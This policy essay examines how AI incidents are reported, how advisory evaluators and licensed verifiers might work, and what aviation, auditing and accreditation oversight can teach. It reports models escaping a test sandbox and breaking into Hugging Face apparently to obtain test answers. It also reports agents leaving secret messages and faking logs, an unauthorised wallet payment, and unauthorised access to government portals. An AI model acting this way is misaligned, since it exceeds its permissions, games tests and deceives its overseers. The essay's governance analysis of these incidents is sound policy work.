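In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. It had confined them to an environment whose only way out was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected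 and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

Jonathan Snow, a homeland security official in California, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so the most plausible category was deception.

Whether the agents' deception counted is debatable. The research group METR found that they had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that bring out deception may not apply. But the deception also had to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which a break-in at one company may not do. The developer makes this judgment first, and the state may never hear of cases it considers too minor. Rebecca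 Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI, which had fought California's first AI safety bill, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

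That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but would probably miss another of OpenAI's incidents. During a test on 26 June, one of its models made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet whose details it had found in public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The model does not seem to have bypassed any security or exposed any secrets. OpenAI knows more about such incidents than legislators do, so its advice is valuable, but a company that drafts the definition also influences which of its future failures it may keep private.

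OpenAI made the request with only days left in the California legislature's session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks.

### Deciding when the public finds out

Unlike CERT/CC, which has a 45-day disclosure deadline, the state laws set no date for publishing an individual incident report. California exempts these reports from public records requests and requires its Office of Emergency Services to produce only a yearly report, starting in January 2027, that combines incidents and leaves out names. Illinois's first yearly report is due by January 2029, so an incident from early 2027 may not appear in one for almost two years. Because the laws cover only a few large developers, even an anonymous description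 of an unusual incident might identify the company, which gives officials a reason to leave out details.

Unlike Chinese officials, state officials cannot stop a developer or a victim from publishing, but they do have discretion over whom to tell. In California, they may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. That list does not include victims or foreign governments. The developer also does not face the threat of publication that makes vendors act quickly when they deal with CERT/CC.

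*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in different states could then compare cases, though each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

### Choosing who sees a model first

Under Trump's June order, a developer can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get a powerful model before its general release. The choice controls access to a tool that competitors may need, although it does not stop anybody from releasing a product.

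Suppose Arden and Birch are rival firms that check power companies' computers for security flaws. A new AI model can find flaws that neither firm's tools detect. The developer and the government choose Arden as a trusted partner, and Arden gets the model six weeks before Birch.

Birch can keep selling its service during the six-week delay. But suppose ten power companies a month choose between the two firms, so 15 choose during the delay. Birch would normally win about half. If Arden can show that it finds more flaws and wins 12 of the 15 contracts, Birch loses four or five that it would otherwise have won. If the contracts last three years, the six-week delay affects Birch for three years. Arden may also use the model to find flaws in Birch's own software.

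The advantage can outlast the general release, because the public may get only a more restricted version, as it did when Anthropic released Fable 5. If that version refuses some of the work that Arden and Birch do, Birch remains at a disadvantage until it gets onto the list.

Keeping the group small makes sense because defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, and every extra partner makes a leak more likely. But Birch has no way to find out why it was left out or who made the decision. The developer may have preferred its own customers, or officials may have preferred a firm they already knew, and the developer and the officials can each refer Birch to the other.

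Partner status is a condition for receiving a benefit, judging by what happens to those who lack it. It would come closer to de facto approval if power companies or their insurers started requiring it. Birch would be better off if other developers had equally good models and chose different partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, and recommends that NIST write some based on what an organisation does. Birch could then check whether it qualifies and complain if a weaker firm gets in. If both firms qualified and there was room for only one, officials would still need a fair way to choose, such as drawing lots or having the firms take turns.

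### Proposals for sharing AI flaws

An outsider who finds a phrase that gets past a model's safeguards may not know whom to tell. The same phrase may work on other companies' models, so telling one developer can leave the others vulnerable. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

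The centre would do for AI models what CERT/CC does for software. Its staff would decide which flaws to pass on and when to publish, so they would have some of CERT/CC's power over developers. A researcher who disagreed could still publish alone, but without legal protection she might be sued. So far developers have adopted parts of the proposal on their own terms, for example by paying outsiders to find certain flaws. The Illinois bill protects developers' own safety staff from retaliation if they report a danger, but not outside researchers.

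The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI, to warn infrastructure companies about threats to and from AI. It set no budget or opening date. Eleven months later, Trump gave the related work of finding and repairing software flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, the largest developers' industry association, also agreed to share information about threats and flaws with each other. Start-ups outside the association have no right to that information.

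### What voluntary disclosure missed

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. On 10 September, 84 days later, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. It found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. The Australian government also had delays, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

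The three state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report this incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if OpenAI had reported it to California, officials there would not have had to tell Australia. A duty to notify the victim would have helped more than a duty to notify a state office.

OpenAI has been disclosing such incidents itself, under a framework it introduced in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had disclosed 19, most of them from May or June. In one, a model got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

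Four of the 19 were new that week. All four dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would not have produced those reports any sooner. That would have required a rule that developers look for incidents, which was part of what OpenAI asked California for. The company says it now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for all its models.

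Voluntary reports can give more detail than the law requires. OpenAI described how the model that used the wallet questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A report to California or Illinois needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and, in some cases, whether the model was being used internally.

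But a voluntary system makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a model escaping its test environment. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. Customers cannot tell whether the other developers had better controls, had not looked for escapes, or had decided to say nothing. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, customers could compare them more fairly.

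### When a report becomes evidence

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the incident but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI did not answer Mission Local's request for comment, so its reasons are unclear. Any company that expects a lawsuit would have reason to set similar limits.

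California's reporting section and the Illinois bill keep reports from the public, but unlike the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, they do not stop officials from punishing a company based on its report alone. Under the Illinois bill, developers must send their reports directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for fines. California may forward reports to the federal government, which forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June with a single letter.

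Consider a developer that cares only about money. Let *R* be the expected cost of the legal trouble that a report would bring, *q* the chance that officials find out about an unreported incident, and *F* the fine for hiding it. Staying silent is cheaper if

R > qF

With a fine of $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, a company that stays silent pays $200,000 on average. A serious investigation could easily cost more than that in lawyers' fees alone. A $3 million fine raises the average to $600,000. Protecting whistleblowers increases *q*, and barring officials from using a report as evidence reduces *R*. This calculation omits the embarrassment of exposure, which may matter more than the fine to a company as prominent as OpenAI.

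Some evidence suggests that developers do not stop reporting when they are investigated. OpenAI was still publishing incidents in October, despite Bonta's investigation. But it was already under intense public scrutiny, and a less famous developer might stop. Reports could also become less useful without becoming less frequent. A cautious lawyer can satisfy the Illinois duty with a few sentences, just as a utility can send the E-ISAC its compulsory reports and share nothing else.

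## Keeping an AI body advisory

Companies are more open with a body that cannot punish or block them, so governments have good reason to keep AI evaluators and report collectors advisory. But people can rarely appeal against advice, so an advisory body may never have to defend a mistaken finding.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Applying this definition to an institution means asking who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

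Bovens insists on consequences because without them the actor is only providing information. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Government auditors, for example, can usually only expose waste, but a parliament that reads their findings can pressure the minister.

UK AISI was transparent when it disclosed the unauthorised actions of models it was testing. Under this definition, the disclosure counts as accountability only if a specific person or body, such as a parliamentary committee, can question the institute and act on the answers.

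An advisory body usually answers to somebody. The commerce secretary can replace CAISI's director, and Congress can cut its budget. But neither has much reason to look into a single test result, and a developer that thinks CAISI has misjudged its model has no forum for its complaint.

### Findings that nobody can appeal

On 20 April 2006 a private plane crashed near an airport in Indiana, killing the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and her four passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Joshi's actions during the approach were the likely cause. Her father hired engineers, who reconstructed the flight from radar data and witness statements and concluded that a second plane had probably got in her way. The NTSB found their methods flawed and kept its finding.

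He then sued, and in *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015) the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the crash. The court could review only decisions with legal consequences, and the NTSB's conclusion had none, partly because Congress has barred people from using the board's accident reports in civil lawsuits. The conclusion did harm the family's reputation and finances, but the judges classed that as a practical consequence, not a legal one. A year later the same court refused to review a letter in which the Transportation Department told the city of Dallas its views on competition at an airport. Southwest Airlines thought the views were wrong, but the court declined because the department had not reached a final decision.

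The judges in Joshi's case contrasted the NTSB with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which gives opinions on whether a planned tower would endanger aircraft. These opinions are technically advisory, but courts review them because other agencies rely on them when deciding whether to let a broadcaster build the tower. By the same reasoning, an AI developer probably could not sue over a bad test result unless another agency relied on it.

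In *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, Green and Pounian (2016) object that the NTSB depends on help from companies that victims may later sue, while the victims cannot take part. Both are lawyers who represent crash victims, but their objection also applies to AI. An evaluator needs access to the developer's model and often help from its engineers, and nobody involved represents the people a bad model would hurt.

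### Recommendations that a regulator must answer

The NTSB can only make recommendations. A regulator such as the FAA decides whether to ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* (2015), the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The law also requires detailed reasons for a refusal and makes the replies public. The NTSB then grades each response as acceptable or unacceptable. The regulator, which has the power, must therefore explain its decisions to the adviser.

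How often regulators accept the advice depends on how one counts. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports that the agency closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptably resolved and 12 as unacceptably resolved, a success rate of 90 per cent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, which counts each recommendation once, lists 67 and 9 in those categories, or 88 per cent. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gave an older lifetime rate of almost 82 per cent for more than 12,100 recommendations.

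These rates leave out recommendations that are still open, and they include recipients such as companies and local governments. Federal transport regulators do worse:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Road safety agency (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
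| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The last column has built up over many years, so it can't simply be added to the other two. Longer records are also poor. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that since 2000, nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA have ended in an unacceptable response or in a new recommendation after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports that the railroad regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

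Some refusals are reasonable, because a regulator has to weigh the cost of a rule and the NTSB does not, but others do harm. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to adopt its earlier advice on avoiding collisions among the contributing factors, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps, as quoted in WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

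Advice can also work quickly and without a formal recommendation. After a light rail vehicle ran past its stopping point in Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 miles an hour to 5.

An AI evaluator could use the same arrangement. If CAISI found a weakness in a model's safeguards, it would send a written recommendation to the developer and to whichever agency has legal power over the model. Both would have to reply, and CAISI would publish the replies once the weakness was fixed. A ninety-day deadline for replies would be far too long, since the government acted against Anthropic's models three days after their release, but a week might be short enough.

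Officials could evade the arrangement by briefing each other orally, leaving no written recommendation to answer. An agency that restricts a model should therefore have to put its evidence on record, whatever the source. The evaluator's independence also matters. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports.

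The NTSB is a better model for incident investigators than for testers, because it usually arrives after an accident, while an evaluator tries to prevent one. A bipartisan bill would create a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An earlier board shows why a statute helps. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly on the NTSB's model, and dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

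### Keeping reports away from enforcers

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

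The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon realised that pilots would not admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which is not a regulator, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA on a form. Two analysts read the form within five working days and may telephone her. They cut off the strip with her name, stamp it with the date and return it to her, then later destroy the report. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* acknowledges that this reporting system has "no direct authority" to correct anything. One such warning led Los Angeles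 airport to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots found hard to identify in bad weather.

The FAA may still learn of the pilot's mistake from radar. She can then show the stamped strip, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it records a violation. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), this protection has four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
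- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached. The FAA reported in 2021 that NASA had never breached anyone's confidentiality.

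NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts. The volume shows that people trust the system, though some surely file mainly to get the strip that proves they reported. It doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users.

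The electricity industry's ISAC also keeps its staff and files separate from NERC's enforcers, but that separation depends on employees obeying a code of conduct. NASA's is stronger because NASA is a separate agency from the regulator and no longer has the reporter's name after it returns the identification strip. An AI evaluator could copy part of this by keeping test records on its own systems, barring its staff from drafting restrictions on models, and deleting data it no longer needs.

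An organization that collects AI incident reports would find it harder to make them anonymous, because thousands of pilots make altitude mistakes but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. An editor could not describe that incident usefully without revealing to the State Department whose model it was.

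One answer is to collect reports from people instead of companies. People who report to NASA do so on their own behalf, according to a 2025 NASA filing. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they may fear being fired or sued over a confidentiality agreement, so they would need protection from their employers more than from the government. The exception for crimes would also need rewriting. Breaking into a computer is a crime, and if a collector had to pass on every report of an agent that seemed to have done so, it would hand over many of the reports it most needs.

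American officials are building a quite different system for reporting AI incidents. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October the White House's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. A day after that appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting incidents to all three. The guidance sensibly covers near-misses too, since one preceded the Dulles crash. But the NSA's director also decides which models fall under Trump's June order, and Hoefer warns that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. Using these channels is therefore more like reporting to the FAA than to NASA.

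### Forbidding others to treat a result as clearance

Printing "advisory only" on a document does not bind the people who use it, as the EPA's disclaimer on its monitoring guidance showed. The NTSB's protection is stronger because it is a law passed by Congress that binds courts and litigants. The agency's rules let litigants use its investigators' factual reports but not its conclusions about the cause of an accident.

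A similar law for an AI evaluator could bar agencies from treating a test result as a licence, requiring one in a contract, or penalising a developer for not having one. It could also bar developers from advertising a result as approval, since a slogan like "tested by CAISI" would lead customers to ask for the test. A charter could not impose all these limits, because it binds only the body itself.

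The obvious way to get around an advisory-only rule is for another agency to act on a finding and give a different reason. After the June letter to Anthropic, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that analysing the risk was CAISI's job, so it is unclear how separate the two bodies' work ever was. Lawmakers could discourage such reliance by requiring any agency that restricts a model to disclose whether it used the evaluator's findings. If it did, the developer could challenge those findings in court, as builders can challenge the FAA's opinions on towers.

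Private reliance is harder to police, because an insurer can informally ask a developer whether its model passed and no inspector will know. The evaluator can make its results harder to use this way by not giving a pass or a score. The FAA gives an opinion on whether a tower is a hazard, and another agency can use that directly in its own decision. Someone reading a ten-page account of what the testers tried and what happened has to use some judgment.

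Keeping an AI body advisory means doing without a simple, trustworthy score, which would help a hospital choose between two models. If lawmakers think that benefit matters more, they should accept that the evaluator will have power over developers and regulate it accordingly.

### Expiry dates

Federal agencies must renew their permission to collect information from the public at least every three years. For the aviation system, NASA has to explain each time what would be lost if the reports stopped, and pilots can comment, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* describes. This process can easily become a formality. The approval for NASA's forms expired on 31 July 2022 and was back in force on 9 August without any change, according to OMB.report.

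The opposite failure is also possible, and a useful body could lapse as the 2015 law on sharing threat information has twice done.

It would be safer to put the expiry date on the tasks a body has gained and leave the body permanent. If Congress authorized CAISI to run a new compulsory test for five years and then did nothing, the test would end and CAISI would go back to voluntary testing. Renewal should require a hearing on everything CAISI does, not only on the test. Legislators could still put the renewal in a large spending bill, but they would have to act to extend the power.

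Test results should expire as well, perhaps after six months or when the developer substantially changes the model. Otherwise a developer could keep citing a favourable report about a model it no longer sells.

### Publishing the methods

Joshi's father could argue with the NTSB because he could get the radar data. To argue with an AI evaluator, a developer or independent researcher needs to know which dangers it tests for, how many attempts the testers make, what counts as success, and how often earlier warnings proved mistaken. The test questions can stay secret. Outside experts with security clearance could rerun a sample of the tests, which would improve on the NTSB's practice of judging complaints about its own work.

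Evaluators can evade this duty by publishing only generalities or by classifying the details, as the government has done with the threshold in Trump's order. But the better an evaluator explains its method, the easier it is for someone else to make that method compulsory, as the Pentagon did with NIST's security guide. Publication therefore works best alongside a law against relying on the results.

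### Who stops a dangerous model?

The most serious objection to keeping an evaluator advisory is that it could not stop a dangerous release, and none of the devices above resolves this. If testers found on a Friday that a model could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, and the developer still planned to release it on Monday, an advisory body could only write a letter, which a company racing its rivals might ignore. Aviation shows that people can die when regulators don't act on good advice, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

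The best reply is that a different authority can stop the release. The NTSB could not close a helicopter route after the Washington collision, but it sent urgent recommendations in March 2025 and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict an AI model by letter. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. When one body tests models and another decides whether to restrict them, testers can report an alarming result without worrying about the consequences of a ban, and the developer knows whose decision to challenge.

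The division between adviser and authority is real only if the authority sometimes disagrees with the advice. When federal agencies almost never rejected the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinions, the service was in effect making the decision. By the same standard, the FAA's many refusals of NTSB recommendations are good evidence that the NTSB is still an adviser, even though some of those refusals did harm. If an AI authority blocked every model that an evaluator criticised, a reviewer would need to examine the disputed cases to tell whether the tests were excellent or the authority was accepting the criticism without judging it.

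The remaining difficulty is time, because an authority that starts considering the evidence on Friday may not finish by Monday. Lawmakers could solve this by having a serious finding automatically delay a release for a few days. But the evaluator could then stop a developer, if only briefly, through its finding alone, so it would need the same safeguards as any other body with the power to decide.

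## Rules for an AI body that does decide

An evaluator whose finding can delay a release, even for a weekend, has gatekeeping power. Lawmakers who want an evaluator to have that power should limit it in the law that grants it. They can borrow limits from merger review, drug regulation, film censorship and the oversight of colleges and hospitals, where long use has shown the weaknesses of those limits.

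The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

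Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September over a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those blocks in federal court. They had published no text, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

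### A power that comes from a statute

When Congress gave the EPA its veto over pollution permits, it set the length of the veto period in the same law. Nobody set such terms for the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Three days later, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that if Washington wants to switch AI models on and off, Congress must supply standards and a defined process. He thought the letter's legal basis was plausible, but he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which it would hardly have needed if the law already covered such use.

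A new statute leaves old powers in place, so officials who find the new procedure slow can go back to them. The House bill is meant to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt.

Officials could still give a different ground. The June letter cited a rule about military intelligence users, and Harvard Law Review observed that the letter never explained what such users could do with the models. A later secretary could cite the same rule and deny that catastrophe was a factor.

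### Criteria that developers can read in advance

The bill would use the same computing threshold as the state disclosure laws, and its heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The department could raise these thresholds to exempt smaller developers, but only Congress could lower them. This would guard against mission creep, but if engineers learn to train a dangerous model with less computing power, officials would need a new law to respond.

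The criterion for an acceptable model is much vaguer. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Two honest officials could apply that test to the same model and disagree. The secretary must also apply testing methods before making a final finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods", so a secretary who publishes none has no such duty.

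Criteria also matter for choosing early users, so the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. But any published list of requirements encourages applicants to write for the assessor. The accreditor of the Pentagon's contractor programme complained of having to do this.

### Written reasons and public figures

In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said it wanted the answers to help enforce voting rights, but its own records suggested a different reason, and Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the stated one seemed "contrived". If the department hadn't been required to give a reason, the judges would have had nothing to compare with the records.

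Under the House bill, an order against a model must describe the conduct that creates the risk, set out the restrictions and state what would end them. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must explain how. The secretary would send each order to four congressional committees within three days and publish final orders with sensitive passages removed. Officials can defeat these requirements by using stock phrases or by removing so much that nobody can follow the argument. The outcome of the census case depended partly on internal e-mails that the challengers obtained.

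The secretary would also report to those committees every six months on the orders issued, lifted and challenged. The public would not see these reports, although anyone can read how many deals investors withdrew from CFIUS review. The reports also would not include how often the department was wrong. That number matters most, because if few models are dangerous, most blocks can be mistaken even with a test that is right nine times in ten.

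A year after its decisions, the department could use better methods to retest a sample of the models it had cleared and blocked, then publish how many verdicts changed. This would give only a rough estimate of its error rate, because nobody can observe the harm a blocked model would have done. With so few developers, the figures could identify companies, so the department might have to wait several years before publishing them.

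### An appeal to someone who can see the evidence

Since Ralls won its case over the Oregon wind farms, CFIUS has had to show companies the unclassified evidence against them, but the decisive evidence may be classified. Britain adopted a partial solution to this problem in 1997, when Parliament set up a special commission to hear deportation appeals that depend on secret intelligence. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, sees all the evidence and argues for the person facing deportation. But once the advocate has read the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, even though that person might be the only one who could explain the evidence.

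An AI developer would be easier to represent. Most disputes would be about what a model can do, and an advocate could ask the developer's engineers technical questions without revealing how the government learned of the problem.

The House bill has no such advocate. A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The secretary would then have to decide within 30 days of the request, hand over the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary or someone the secretary appoints would run the hearing, and the bill does not explain how to handle classified evidence at it. Courts could not review a provisional order, which can last 45 days, until a final order replaced it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before a judge examined its reasons.

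### Testers who do not write the test

The NSA director sets the secret threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor. Its candidates are two centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

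These centres already have secure buildings, staff and contracts, which should limit the cost and delay of adding a step. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on government money rather than developers' money. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four, and the Institute for Defense Analyses runs its centre for the NSA itself. An assessor that regularly contradicted the agency would therefore be contradicting its own customer. One remedy would be to add a laboratory with a different sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, and to publish how often assessors and the agency disagree.

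Separation also creates queues. The Pentagon suspended outside certification of its contractors partly because there were too few assessors.

### Licensed private verifiers

The House bill would create a market in such testing. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

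1. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults.
4. The verifier has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

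Only the secretary could then stop the model. Supporters of this design hope that private firms will work faster than a government agency and that a president will find it harder to pressure them. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way, who wants compulsory vetting, sets out both sides in his memo *Check Before Launch* (2026). He warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps because the laboratories pay them, and that they would struggle to get classified information. He also notes that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it, which is an advantage to a critic of licensing.

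Firms paying their own examiners is an old problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

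The House bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the department. But it would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report every doubt, but the need to keep clients would discourage them from doing so, and nobody knows which incentive would be stronger.

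The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might enter the business without that protection. But fear of damages gives a private body like the boiler engineers' society a reason to police its own members. If verifiers were protected, the department's licensing staff would have to supply that pressure.

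### How the government oversees colleges' and hospitals' gatekeepers

American students can use federal grants and loans only at a college that a recognised accreditor has approved. The accreditors are private, and colleges pay them. The education secretary recognises them for up to five years at a time under published criteria. An 18-member committee, appointed by the secretary and the leaders of both parties in Congress, advises on these decisions. An accreditor must give a college the reasons for its decisions and let it appeal. An accreditor that loses recognition can appeal to the secretary and then go to court.

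The case of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools shows how slowly this works. It had approved campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that collapsed in 2015 after regulators accused it of inflating its graduates' job prospects. The department withdrew recognition in December 2016. In 2018 a judge ruled that officials had ignored evidence the accreditor had submitted, and a new education secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored recognition. The department withdrew it permanently in 2022. By then the accreditor had also approved a university in South Dakota where reporters could find no students or teachers.

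The college system did handle the loss of an accreditor well, by letting colleges keep receiving federal aid for up to 18 months while they look for another. AI developers would need the same grace period, or the department could not remove a bad verifier without leaving its clients without one. Recognition also gives a government influence over private judgement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the education secretary to act against accreditors whose diversity requirements he considered unlawful. Whether or not he was right, a future president could put similar pressure on AI verifiers through their licences.

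The 1965 law that created Medicare counted hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit, as meeting most of the programme's conditions. Because its role was written into the law, officials could not remove the commission as a gatekeeper. Other accreditors had to satisfy the government first. In 2004 GAO examined 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had also visited. The state inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the commission had found none in 123 of those. Some difference is expected when two teams visit at different times, but this gap is large.

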